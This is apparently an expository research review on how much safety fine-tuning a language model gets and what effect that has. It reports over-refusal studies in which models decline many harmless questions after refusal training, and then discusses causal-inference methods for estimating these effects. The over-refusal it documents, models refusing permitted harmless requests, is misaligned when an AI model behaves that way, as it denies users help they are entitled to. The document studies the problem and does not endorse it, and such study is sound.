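After training on 2,000 safety examples, Bianchi and colleagues' LLaMA 7B was excessively cautious in its answers to more than half of 50 harmless questions, such as where to shoot a photo. Whether this side effect grows with the dose depends heavily on the content of the examples. Kim and Kim trained on three versions of each response: a bare refusal, an explanation of why the request is harmful, or both. The table gives the percentage of harmless questions in XSTest, a test of over-refusal, that each model answered after 256 and after 2,048 examples:

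| Base model | Refusal only | Explanation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48 → 16 | 71 → 70 | 39 → 35 |
| Mistral-7B | 56 → 41 | 75 → 68 | 49 → 43 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 50 → 40 | 68 → 60 | 44 → 42 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31 → 20 | 65 → 54 | 37 → 34 |

Explanations alone gave the fewest needless refusals in every model and at every dose. For Llama-3.1-8B, the extra examples raised needless refusals by 32 points if they were bare refusals and by 1 point if they were explanations, which is another instance of the consistency problem. Training on explanations did reduce safety slightly. On a second set of harmful requests, Mistral trained on 512 explanations complied 12 percent of the time, compared with 2 or 3 percent for the other two versions.

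Kim and Kim think that stock refusal sentences teach a model to react to alarming words. In one test, they tied refusal sentences to a single keyword in the training data. When the keyword was "steal", Mistral answered 40 percent of harmless questions about stealing, down from 68 percent.

In *Think Before Refusal*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) kept the amount of safety data fixed and changed only the responses. They fine-tuned 15 base models of 2 to 70 billion parameters on 2,000 examples, 200 of which concerned safety. After ordinary safety tuning, Llama-2-70B answered 64 percent of the harmless XSTest questions. When each refusal in the training data was preceded by reasoning written by GPT-4, the model answered 96 percent and still complied with no more than 1 percent of harmful requests. Changing the content of the safety data can therefore have as large an effect as changing its amount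 eightfold.

Another way to raise the dose is to train on the same examples repeatedly. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, trained Qwen3-8B for 12 passes over about 40,000 requests for political manipulation, each paired with a refusal, and saved the model after every pass. They measured unsafe answers on three general tests of harmful requests and needless refusals on XSTest:

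| Training data | Passes | Unsafe answers | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 26.3% | 2.0% |
| Refusals | 4 | 0.1% | 74.0% |
| Refusals | 12 | 0.2% | 70.0% |
| Refusals and about 5,000 harmless examples | 12 | 20.6% | 3.0% |

The last two rows are averages over two random seeds, and the final row uses an earlier set of about 32,000 refusals. After four passes, the model had almost stopped giving unsafe answers on any subject, but it also refused three-quarters of harmless questions. Eight more passes changed little.

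Adding harmless examples brought needless refusals almost back to their original level. It also reversed most of the drop in unsafe answers, although the model still refused 76 percent of requests for political manipulation, compared with 84 percent without the harmless examples. Most of the broad improvement in safety therefore seems to have been a general reluctance to answer, which an analyst who recorded only unsafe answers would have missed.

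Saved checkpoints let researchers compare many amounts of safety training without a separate run for each, but a checkpoint from the fourth pass is not quite the same as a model trained for only four passes. The learning rate declined gradually over the whole run, so after four passes it was still at more than three-quarters of its peak. A run designed to last four passes would have ended with a learning rate near zero.

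Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, offer an explanation for why useful and needless refusals rise together. They repeated Bianchi and colleagues' procedure with 1,000 safety examples on Llama-3-8B and on Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. As training went on, the models refused more toxic prompts and, in step with that, more harmless prompts that merely looked toxic. Suppose that the model takes one small training step on a toxic prompt x paired with a refusal. The effect on its chance of refusing another prompt x′ is roughly

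ΔP(refusal | x′) ∝ K(x′, x)

where K measures how similarly the model's outputs for the two prompts respond to a change in its weights. Lu and colleagues tracked K for 25 toxic prompts, 25 toxic-looking ones and 25 ordinary ones. It was high between the first two groups throughout training, so each step that taught the model to refuse a toxic prompt also pushed it towards refusing a toxic-looking one. If this is right, over-refusal starts with the first examples and does not wait for an excessive dose. By the end, the two larger models refused more than 90 percent of toxic prompts and the smallest more than 75 percent, while refusals of toxic-looking prompts had passed 20 percent.

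### The same dose in different models

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues' four models differed greatly in how much preference training they could receive before their refusal rates rose. On two sets of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts, Llama-3.1-70B began to refuse much more often after about 2,000 preference pairs, and its refusal rate passed 20 percent near 4,000. The other three models' refusal rates stayed fairly stable up to about 6,500 pairs.

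The researchers then trained two of those three on 10,000 to 100,000 pairs. With 50,000 pairs, Llama-3.1-8B refused up to 35 percent of one set of harmless prompts and 70 percent of the other. Qwen-2.5-72B remained stable even with 100,000 pairs, although its scores on a group of general benchmarks fell by around 10 percent.

These comparisons vary more than the amount of safety training. The sets of 10,000 pairs or more included prompts from other sources, so their content differed too. The two large models also trained with ten times the learning rate of the small ones, and in batches of 64 pairs instead of 8. One pass over 2,000 pairs therefore gave an 8-billion-parameter model 250 updates but a 70-billion-parameter model only about 31. Llama-3.1-70B's early rise in refusals could come from its size or from these settings.

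The contrast between the two large models is more informative because they used the same settings. But each model trained on its own unsafe answers, so the contrast could reflect differences in the models, in their training data, or both. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues searched the developers' technical reports for a reason why Llama models respond so much more strongly than Qwen models and did not find one.

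Models can respond to the same change in opposite directions. When López-Ávila and colleagues built their training data, some prompts at first failed to produce a usable refusal. For one version of the data, the researchers retried those prompts with stronger instructions. For another, they used generic refusals borrowed from other prompts. They trained Qwen3-8B and a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on each version for 12 passes, with the same harmless examples added. Qwen3-8B refused 84.2 percent of the political requests with the first version and 79.5 percent with the second. The DeepSeek model refused 54.4 percent with the first and 79.2 percent with the second. Qwen3-8B's 5-point drop may be due to chance, but the DeepSeek model's 25-point rise is almost certainly too large for chance to explain.

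Averaging over such models can give a curve that describes none of them. Suppose that four models each refuse 5 percent of harmless requests up to some dose and 45 percent beyond it, and that the jump comes at a different dose in each:

| Dose (thousand examples) | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 45% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 15% |
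| 6 | 45% | 45% | 5% | 5% | 25% |
| 8 | 45% | 45% | 45% | 5% | 35% |
| 10 | 45% | 45% | 45% | 45% | 45% |

The average refusal rate rises linearly, by exactly 5 percentage points per thousand examples. But at 6 thousand examples, where the average is 25 percent, two models refuse 5 percent of the time and two refuse 45 percent of the time.

Suppose that every developer accepts an average needless-refusal rate of 15 percent and uses 4 thousand examples. Model A's developer gets 45 percent needless refusals, while model D's developer could have used another 4 thousand examples without harm. Assigning doses at random would not fix this, because there is no confounding and the average is correct. A developer who wants to know the dose at which its own model's needless refusals jump has to test that model or find a recorded feature that predicts the jump.

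### When the data mix changes the effect

Adjustment can handle a data mix that influences both the dose and the score. It is less useful when the data mix changes how much later training helps, because the effect is then a different number for each mix. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, found a large change of this kind. They pretrained Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an internet forum known for toxic posts. The toxic share ranged from 0 to 25 percent in steps of 5, with two seeds for each. Then they applied the same post-training to the models and rated the toxicity of their output from 0 to 100:

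| Pretraining data | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41.4 | 39.3 | 38.9 |
| 10 percent toxic | 49.5 | 37.6 | 27.5 |

Preference training reduced toxicity by only 2.5 points in the clean model, but by 22 points in the model trained on some 4chan data. That model was more toxic than the clean one before post-training but less toxic afterward. Results were about the same when toxic data made up 15 percent of the mix, and the benefit began to shrink at 20 percent. If a sample contained equal numbers of the two kinds of model, a regression without an interaction between data mix and preference training would estimate a reduction of about 12 points, which again does not match the effect for either kind.

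Li and colleagues think that a model learns a more distinct internal representation of toxicity when its pretraining data contains more toxic text, which makes toxicity easier to suppress later. Simple classifiers detected toxic text from the model's internal activations more accurately after pretraining with 4chan data, which supports this explanation. The experiment used general-purpose post-training data and measured toxic language, so the result may not apply to refusing harmful requests. Because the amount of clean text stayed constant, raising the toxic share also increased the total amount of pretraining text.

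*Alignment Pretraining* varied the amount of text about AI behaviour in the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems lowered a misalignment score from 45 to 9 percent, while adding documents about misaligned AI raised it. Post-training reduced these differences but did not remove them. The same post-training must therefore have changed some models more than others, so here, too, its effect depended on the pretraining data.

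Developers can also remove text from the pretraining data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) presents this filtering as a way to give open-weight models safeguards that are hard to remove by tampering. A developer could filter heavily and then use very few refusal examples. Measured by the number of examples, that model's dose of safety training would be close to zero, and any safety that came from the filtering would appear to have arisen without safety training.

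The harmless examples in the fine-tuning data also matter. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) took a version of Llama 3 with its refusals removed and trained it on harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with answers. The trained model refused 96 percent of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K when the harmless requests were around 22,000 ordinary instructions, but only 1 percent when they were 248 requests that reused the wording of the harmful ones. However, attacks on one safety test succeeded 8.0 percent of the time with the smaller set, compared with 1.4 percent with the larger set and 85.7 percent before training.

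Xue and colleagues also varied the weight α of the refusals in the training objective, giving the harmless examples a weight of 1 − α. The model refused 71 percent of harmless rewrites of its harmful training prompts when α was 0.2, and all of them when α was 1. Raising α to 1 also reduced the weight of the harmless examples to zero, so the 29-point difference is the combined effect of more refusal training and less training on harmless examples.

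### Few seeds, small models and fixed settings

Few of these experiments repeat a run often enough to measure chance variation. López-Ávila and colleagues used two seeds for each of three training recipes and compared the results after the same number of training passes. Refusals of harmless questions differed between seeds by up to 8 points, and unsafe answers by up to 2.3 points.

For the model trained only on refusals, the rate of needless refusals had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across the two seeds after 12 passes. If that is typical, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 2.3 × √2 = 3.2 points, and gaps of less than about 6 points could easily be chance. Llama's 32-point loss from bare refusals in Kim and Kim's experiment is much larger than that, but several changes in their table are smaller. More checkpoints from the same run would not help much,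 because they all share one seed.

The experiments are also much smaller than the commercial safety training they represent. Bianchi and colleagues, Kim and Kim, and López-Ávila and colleagues all trained low-rank adapters, which leave the original weights frozen and learn a small set of additional ones. A commercial developer usually mixes its safety data into millions of other examples and adds reinforcement learning.

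This makes it hard even to place a real model on one of the experimental curves. The Olmo 3 post-training mix has 10,957 CoCoNot examples, more than five times Bianchi and colleagues' largest dose. But those examples are only about 0.5 percent of the mix, roughly the same share as in the smallest dose, 100 examples in 20,100. Olmo 3 is well past the early gains if the effect depends on the number of examples, but has barely started on them if it depends on the share. An experiment that varied the number of safety examples and the amount of other data separately could settle this. Kim and Kim's experiments don't settle it, because the main ones used only 1,024 general examples. If they kept that number at every dose, the safety share rose from 20 to 67 percent as the number of safety examples rose from 256 to 2,048.

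Another limit is that these experiments hold the other training settings fixed. This helps isolate the effect of safety training, but the result may depend on the settings chosen. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, show that this can happen when comparing datasets. They trained a 125-million-parameter model on two versions of a web dataset, one with duplicates removed more strictly than the other. At one common learning rate, the original version gave a lower loss and better benchmark scores. At a slightly higher learning rate, the stricter version did better on both measures. Each result was an average over three seeds, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

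A single training step shows how this can happen. Let η be the learning rate, g the gradient of the loss on the training data, v the gradient of the loss on the test data, and H the curvature of the test loss. The step changes the test loss by about

−η v·g + (η²/2) gᵀHg

The first term is larger in magnitude when the training data move the model in a direction that improves its test score. The second term measures the harm from overshooting. When the learning rate η is tiny, the first term determines which dataset is better, but the second term grows with the square of η and can reverse the ranking.

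Wang and colleagues measured loss and general ability, but the same problem could affect a comparison of safety doses. Suppose that a score combining safety and helpfulness comes out as follows:

| Safety examples | Low learning rate | High learning rate | Best of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 84 | 80 | 84 |
| 5,000 | 82 | 86 | 86 |

The effect of the larger amount of safety training is −2 points at the low learning rate, +6 at the high one, and +2 if the developer retunes the learning rate for each amount. All three are causal effects, but a developer that always retunes needs the third, which an experiment with fixed settings does not measure.

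Retuning at every dose multiplies the number of training runs. Wang and colleagues suggest training the small models with a very low learning rate instead. When they did this with 23 pretraining data recipes, the rankings from a 125-million-parameter model had a correlation above 0.95 with those from a fully tuned one-billion-parameter model. This would help a developer who only needs to pick the best of several recipes. It would help less in deciding how much safety data to buy, because a ranking does not show the size of the gain, and they tested the method on pretraining loss rather than on refusals after fine-tuning.

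## Designs and bounds for unrecorded training choices

Some research designs work without a record of every training choice because they compare models whose unrecorded choices are the same or differ only by accident. Each design replaces exchangeability with another assumption, which is sometimes easier to believe. Where no such comparison exists, an analyst can calculate how strong the effect of an unrecorded choice would have to be to overturn a result.

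### Models that share a base

Two fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B have the same architecture, pretraining data and pretraining compute, so the effects of these can't be mistaken for the effect of the dose when the two are compared. This holds even if nobody outside Alibaba knows what the data were. To make this kind of comparison in a regression, the analyst gives each base model its own intercept. The method still assumes that people who add more safety data to a base don't also make other post-training choices that affect safety. A shared base does not guarantee this, as the two branches of Olmo 3 showed.

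Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) conducted the largest study of this kind, *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*. They started from 4,576 models on a public leaderboard, identified the base model of 3,360, and analysed more than 1,500 of them on six benchmarks. The benchmarks measure capabilities, not safety, but the results show how much the base model matters. For filling in missing scores for versions of Qwen2.5-14B, a method that used only other versions of that model was more accurate than one that used the whole leaderboard.

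Jin and colleagues also inferred a causal graph in which general ability improves instruction following, and both can affect advanced mathematics. In their model, the six test scores are mixtures of three hidden abilities, which follow

z₁ = e₁

z₂ = a z₁ + e₂

z₃ = b z₁ + c z₂ + e₃

Here z₁ is general ability, z₂ instruction following and z₃ mathematics, and each e is a separate source of variation among models with the same base. The graph rests on three assumptions:

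- All the relationships are linear.
- The abilities combine into test scores in the same way for every base model, although a, b and c may differ.
- The sources are independent of one another and not normally distributed. With normal sources, many different sets of sources would fit the scores equally well.

Independence is the hardest assumption to believe. It fails if people who add instruction data usually add mathematics data too, just as exchangeability fails if people who add safety data also tune more carefully. Jin and colleagues allow some dependence and measure it with an "inexactness" coefficient, roughly the share of each ability's own variation that comes from the other sources. The coefficient was 0.04 for four base models, after they left out a fifth, Qwen2-7B, that did not seem to fit the pattern. A low value means that their graph fits those four models well, but it doesn't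 establish that the graph's arrows are causal.

They did run an experiment, fine-tuning base models directly on the instruction-following test. The scores before and after, in percent, were:

| Base model | Instruction following | Advanced mathematics | General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12 → 50 | 5 → 5 | 33 → 33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33 → 50 | 23 → 28 | 44 → 44 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36 → 55 | 29 → 32 | 53 → 52 |
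| Gemma-2-9B | 16 → 63 | 13 → 12 | 41 → 40 |

Jin and colleagues see support here for the arrow from instruction following to mathematics, but the sizes don't match well. The graph's weight c is 0.27 for Llama-3-8B, 0.59 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.54 for Qwen2.5-14B. If the hidden ability rose point for point with the test score, mathematics should have improved by about 10 points in each of these models, but it improved by 0, 5 and 3. Training on the test may have raised the score more than the ability, which would explain part of the gap. Gemma-2-9B is not one of the four base models in the graph.

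### What developer fixed effects leave in

Developer fixed effects remove the influence of a company's lasting traits, such as its attitude to risk, if those traits add the same amount to all its models' scores. They do not remove the influence of anything that changes from one model to the next, and Mertens and colleagues found large unexplained differences between models from the same developer.

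When developers choose a model's safety-training dose in response to their previous model's score, the estimated effect is biased even if the developers have identical traits. Suppose that safety training has no effect and every model has an expected safety score of 70, but luck moves each score up or down by 5 points. Developers whose first model scores 65 add 2 thousand safety examples to their second, while those whose first model scores 75 keep the dose the same. The second models average 70 in both groups, so the average score rises by 5 points in the group that added examples and falls by 5 in the other. A regression with developer fixed effects and a common time trend therefore estimates that the extra examples raised scores by 10 points.

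This bias shrinks as each developer contributes more models, but few developers have released dozens of comparable ones. The bias is much less of a concern if the analyst knows that a company sets its doses in advance, for example in an annual budget.

### Checkpoints of one run

Saved checkpoints from one training run differ only in how far training has gone. If safety examples make up a fixed share p of the data, then after s examples the model has trained on ps safety examples and (1 − p)s others. Both counts grow in proportion to s, so no regression on these checkpoints can separate the effect of safety data from the effect of more training in general.

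A second training run with neutral text in place of the safety examples would solve this, because the analyst could compare the two runs at the same step. But that would be a controlled experiment, and outsiders compare existing models to avoid the cost of running one.

### Difference-in-differences

For some questions about training, a single run provides a comparison group. In *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) measured memorisation, which they define as the effect that training on a passage has on the model's ability to predict it. They used Pythia, a family of eight open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, whose checkpoints and training data order are public.

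A model gets better at predicting nearly all text as it trains, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate memorisation. *Difference-in-differences* subtracts the improvement on passages that the model never trained on:

effect = (after − before, trained passages) − (after − before, held-out passages)

If the log-probability of trained passages rises by 20 and that of held-out passages by 15, the estimated effect is 5. The design needs two assumptions:

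- *Parallel trends*: without training on them, the trained passages would have improved as much as the held-out ones did.
- *No anticipation*: training on a passage has no effect before it happens.

The two groups can start at different levels. This helps when, for instance, developers have removed duplicates from the training text but not from the held-out text.

Lesci and colleagues scored 14,300 training passages and 2,000 held-out ones at 96 checkpoints. Larger models memorised more strongly and for longer. The immediate effect of a passage rose and fell with the learning rate. By the end of the first pass through the data, the most recent passages had left the strongest traces, and many earlier ones had left no detectable trace. If safety examples fade in a similar way, a thousand of them near the end of a run would affect the final model more than a thousand near the start.

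König and colleagues point out that interference threatens designs like this one, because all the passages share one set of model parameters. The problem is severe for safety training, because developers do it mainly to make models refuse harmful prompts that are not in the training data. Suppose that a model's refusals rise from 20 to 90 percent on the harmful prompts in its training data and from 20 to 80 percent on other harmful prompts. Difference-in-differences subtracts the 60-point rise on the other prompts as if it were a background trend, and so gives an effect of 10 points.

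Interference is less of a problem when the units are developers instead of passages, but the parallel trends assumption is harder to defend. An analyst would compare a developer that raised its dose between two models with one that didn't. The feedback example above violates the assumption because the developers that raised their doses were likely to improve anyway.

The estimated effect can also depend on the scale. Suppose the share of safe answers rose from 60 to 75 percent at the company that raised its dose, and from 90 to 95 percent at the other. In percentage points, the estimated effect is 15 − 5 = +10. In log-odds, the first company gained 0.69 and the second 0.75, so the estimated effect is slightly negative. Trends cannot in general be parallel on both scales, so the analyst has to decide on which scale parallel trends are more plausible.

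### Discontinuities

A *regression discontinuity* design uses a rule that changes the treatment abruptly at a cutoff. Language models read text as fragments from a fixed vocabulary. The most common methods for building the vocabulary add fragments one at a time, in an order set by a formula, and stop at a preset cutoff, such as 32,000 fragments. The last few fragments added are very similar to the first few left out.

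Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, used this cutoff to measure how having its own vocabulary entry changes the probability that a model gives to a piece of text. Let r be a fragment's rank, and let W be 1 if the fragment is in the vocabulary and 0 if not. They fitted

Y = f(r) + ψW + noise

where Y is the average log-probability of the fragment's characters, f is a smooth function and ψ is the jump at the cutoff. The key assumption is continuity: if no fragment near the cutoff had an entry, or if all of them did, the expected log-probability would change smoothly with rank.

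In a model with 57 million parameters, the jump was 2.88, from −10.60 to −7.72, which makes the text about 17 times as probable. In a model with 850 million parameters, the jump was around 1, which makes the text about 2.7 times as probable. The estimate was unstable with windows of fewer than 500 fragments and became stable with at least 1,000 on each side of the cutoff. With a narrow window, the estimate depends less on the shape of f but is noisier. Lesci and colleagues had to train their own models because developers rarely publish which fragments fell just outside the vocabulary.

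A similar rule for safety training might require an extra round for every model that answers more than 5 percent of harmful requests in an internal test. Models at 4.9 and 5.1 percent would be nearly alike, and luck in the test would often decide which of them got the extra round. But the design needs many models near the cutoff, and one company may have only a few. Teams that want to avoid the extra round could also adjust a model until it scores 4.9, so the models just below the cutoff would differ from those just above it. Even a good estimate would cover only the effect of one extra round on models near 5 percent, not the whole dose-response curve.

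### An instrument for the dose

An *instrument* is a variable that shifts the dose but has no other connection to the safety score. The date a labelling contract ran out could be a good instrument, even though it was a bad variable to adjust for. *An Omitted Variable Bias Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Instrumental Variables* (Cinelli and Hazlett, 2021) uses an example from the economist David Card, who studied how schooling affects earnings. Education costs less for people who grow up near a college, and Card argued that the distance affects their earnings only by changing how long they study.

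An instrument for safety-training intensity must meet three conditions:

1. It changes the dose.
2. It shares no causes with the safety score.
3. It affects the score only through the dose.

An analyst can check the first condition with records of the doses. The other two are assumptions. Cinelli and Hazlett call violations of the third condition "side-effects". If all three conditions hold and the effect is linear, the effect equals the change in the average score divided by the change in the average dose.

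Suppose a supplier of safety data goes out of business. Models finished during the following two months get 4 thousand examples instead of 6 thousand and score 78 instead of 80. The estimated effect is 2/2 = 1 point per thousand examples. The second condition is plausible here if the supplier failed for reasons unrelated to the developer. It would be much less plausible if the developer had ended the contract to save money, because the same cost-cutting might also have affected tuning.

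The third condition is the most likely to fail. The supplier may also have written examples of helpful answers, or the developer may have filled the gap with synthetic refusals. Suppose the true effect is 0.5 points per thousand and losing the supplier's other data lowers the score by another point. The total drop is again 2 points, and the estimate is twice the true effect. The same side effect distorts the estimate more when the instrument changes the dose less. If the shortage had removed only 500 safety examples, the estimate would be (0.25 + 1)/0.5 = 2.5, or five times the true effect.

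A scheduling shock is a worse candidate because a company that brings a launch forward by a month probably cuts short all of post-training, not just the tuning. A supply shock limited to refusal data would be better, but it would still count as a single event, even if it affected many of one developer's models.

Estimates that rely on instruments can be fragile. *Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference* (2025) reanalyses a study of protest and reports a robustness value of 0.331 for ordinary adjustment but 0.017 for an instrument. A lower value means that smaller violations of the assumptions can account for the estimate.

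### Negative controls

A *negative control* is an outcome that unrecorded confounders affect but the treatment should not. A general-knowledge score is a natural candidate. The analyst regresses it on the dose with the same covariates as the safety regression, and a clear slope suggests confounding. The placebo test described earlier, on base models' safety scores, works the same way.

In the compute-and-tuning example, the safety estimate adjusted for compute was 0.53 and the true effect was 0.20. Suppose that tuning raises knowledge scores by 0.4, as much as it raises safety scores, and that the dose does not affect knowledge scores. The slope of knowledge on dose, adjusted for compute, is then 0.4 × 0.3/0.36 = 0.33. This equals the bias in the safety estimate, so subtracting it gives the true effect of 0.20. But if tuning raised knowledge scores by only 0.2, the slope would be 0.17 and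 subtracting it would leave 0.37, so the test is better for detecting bias than for correcting it.

The test fails if safety training affects the control score. If a unit of dose lowered the knowledge score by 0.33, it would exactly cancel the effect of tuning. The slope would be zero and the analyst would see no warning, although the safety estimate would still be wrong by 0.33. Without confounding, the same side effect would cause a false alarm. Reasoning tests are especially risky controls because Xie and colleagues found a loss of reasoning accuracy.

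Jin and colleagues' fine-tuning changed MMLU-Pro scores by at most 1 point in any of their four models, which suggests that a knowledge test would be safer. But a score that hardly responds to post-training may not respond to tuning during post-training either, and would then miss the confounder the analyst is looking for. A passed test is therefore weak evidence against confounding. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, write that null results on placebo tests are "certainly not dispositive", because the worrying variables are the unobserved ones.

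### The robustness value

Cinelli and Hazlett's own approach is to calculate how much confounding it would take to remove an estimate. Take a linear regression of the safety score on the dose and the recorded covariates, and define two shares for a hidden choice such as tuning:

- r_D is the share of the variation in dose it explains, among the variation that the covariates leave unexplained.
- r_Y is the share of the variation in score it explains, among the variation that the covariates and the dose leave unexplained.

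The size of the bias from omitting it is then

|bias| = se × √( df × r_Y r_D / (1 − r_D) )

where se is the standard error of the dose coefficient and df is the degrees of freedom, the number of models minus the number of fitted coefficients. The estimate itself is t standard errors from zero. A hidden choice removes it completely when the bias is as large as the estimate, which requires

r_Y r_D / (1 − r_D) = t²/df

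The *robustness value* RV is the solution when the two shares are equal. Writing f² for t²/df and setting both shares to RV gives RV² + f² RV − f² = 0, so

RV = ½ ( √(f⁴ + 4f²) − f² )

With t = 4 and 80 degrees of freedom, f² is 16/80 = 0.2 and RV is ½(√0.84 − 0.2) = 0.358. A hidden choice would have to explain about 36 percent of the remaining variation in both dose and score to remove the estimate. Less is enough to do other damage:

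| Result of including the hidden choice | Share of dose | Share of score |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate falls to zero | 35.8% | 35.8% |
| The estimate falls by half | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| The estimate loses significance at the 5 percent level | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| The estimate falls to zero, if the hidden choice explains all the remaining variation in score | 16.7% | 100% |

The formula also gives an upper limit on the bias from several hidden choices acting together. A larger sample does not make an estimate more robust to confounding. With the same t of 4 but 800 degrees of freedom, the robustness value is 13 percent, because the dose explains less of the variation in the scores.

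An unrecorded training choice can substantially bias an estimate even when its associations with dose and score are both below the robustness value. With 80 degrees of freedom, the compute-and-tuning example would have a t-statistic of about 4.2 and a robustness value of 37 percent. Tuning explains 25 percent of the remaining variation in dose and 26 percent of the remaining variation in score, so it cannot reduce the estimate to zero, but it still accounts for 0.33 of the estimated 0.53.

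The equal shares can also mislead when each developer gives all its models the same dose, a problem that *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) analyses. A hidden trait of the developer can then explain differences in score only between developers. If only 40 percent of the remaining variation in score is between developers, a trait that explains 36 percent of all the remaining variation explains 90 percent of the part it could explain. The same 36 percent share of the variation in dose would be a much weaker relationship, because dose varies only between developers.

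### Comparing hidden tuning with recorded compute

Analysts can't tell from the data whether tuning explains 5 percent of the remaining variation or 50, so they often judge its strength by comparison with a recorded covariate. Cinelli and Hazlett do this for a study which found that, among survivors of attacks on villages in Darfur, people who had been injured were more in favour of peace. The robustness value was 13.9 percent. A confounder as strong as gender would explain 1 percent of the remaining variation in injury and 12 percent of that in attitudes, too little to reduce the estimate to zero. The comparison is fairly convincing because the attackers could see people's gender and knew little else about them.

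For language models, compute is the obvious benchmark. Let k be the variation in dose that tuning explains, divided by the variation that compute explains. If the two are independent, then

r_D = k × R² / (1 − R²)

where R² is the share of the variation in dose due to compute, 0.64 in the example. The conclusion depends heavily on k:

| Assumed k | Share of remaining dose variation due to tuning | Share of remaining score variation needed to remove the estimate |
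|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 18% | More than 100%, so impossible |
| 0.14 (true value) | 25% | 66% |
| 0.30 | 53% | 19% |
| 0.50 | 89% | 3% |

An analyst who believes that tuning is a tenth as important as compute in setting the dose can rule out a zero effect, but one who believes it is half as important can rule out almost nothing. Both beliefs sound reasonable, and outsiders have no measurements of how tuning relates to the dose. The choice is therefore a judgement about how AI companies work, and someone who has worked on post-training could probably make it better than a statistician.

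Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett warn in *sensemakr*, a guide to software for these calculations, that skipping this formula and assuming tuning has the same shares as compute has in the fitted regression can badly understate the bias. This is because leaving out tuning also distorts the estimates for compute, which serves as the benchmark. In the example, compute has a true effect of 0.5 on safety, but its coefficient in the regression without tuning is 0.23. Assuming that tuning is only as strong as compute appears in that regression would therefore understate the bias from tuning that is as strong as compute really is.

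Compute and tuning may also be correlated, since rich companies can afford better staff. According to *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias* (2022), several earlier sensitivity methods can give wrong answers about robustness when such a correlation exists. Cinelli and Hazlett's benchmark covers only the part of tuning that the recorded covariates do not predict. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) still lists robustness measures as an open problem in sensitivity analysis.

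### Bounds on the whole curve

The robustness value applies to one coefficient in a linear regression. Jesson, Solal and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Sensitivity and Uncertainty Analyses for Causal-Effect Estimates of Continuous-Valued Interventions*, instead put bounds around a dose-response curve of any shape. Their method limits how much a variant's potential outcome could reveal about its dose, beyond what the recorded covariates reveal:

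1/Λ ≤ p(t | x) / p(t | Y(t), x) ≤ Λ

The numerator is the density of dose t among variants with covariates x. The denominator is the same density among only those variants that also have a particular potential outcome at that dose. Exchangeability makes the two equal, so Λ = 1 gives the ordinary adjusted curve. As Λ grows without limit, the bounds on the average potential outcome widen to the full range of the scores.

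To find the upper bound, the analyst gives high observed scores a weight of Λ and low ones a weight of 1/Λ, choosing the cutoff that makes the weighted average largest. The lower bound reverses the weights. Suppose that similar variants with 1,000 safety examples score 60 or 80 equally often, and those with 5,000 score 64 or 84:

| Λ | Average score at 1,000 | Average score at 5,000 | Effect of the larger dose |
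|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 74 | 4 |
| 1.2 | 68.2 to 71.8 | 72.2 to 75.8 | 0.4 to 7.6 |
| 1.3 | 67.4 to 72.6 | 71.4 to 76.6 | −1.1 to 9.1 |
| 2 | 64 to 76 | 68 to 80 | −8 to 16 |

The conclusion that more safety training helps holds only up to a Λ of about 1.22. Density ratios are hard to interpret intuitively, so Jesson and colleagues also express Λ as the width of the interval divided by the full range of scores left unexplained. Here a Λ of 1.2 corresponds to 18 percent of that range and a Λ of 2 to 60 percent.

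They applied the method to satellite data on how air pollution affects the thickness of clouds, which weather also influences. As they allowed for more hidden confounding, the band around the curve widened to include both a strong response and almost none, two hypotheses that climate scientists were still debating. The bounds could not settle that debate, but they showed how little confounding it took for the data to fit both hypotheses.

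The limit on the density ratio is demanding because it has to hold for every variant, including extreme ones. In the compute-and-tuning example, no finite Λ satisfies it if all the variables are normally distributed. Knowing how well a variant would score makes predictions of its dose slightly more precise. Very unusual doses then become far less likely, so the ratio grows without limit as doses become more extreme. An analyst who chooses a Λ of 1.2 is therefore assuming that hidden choices only modestly affect the dose of even the most unusual model.
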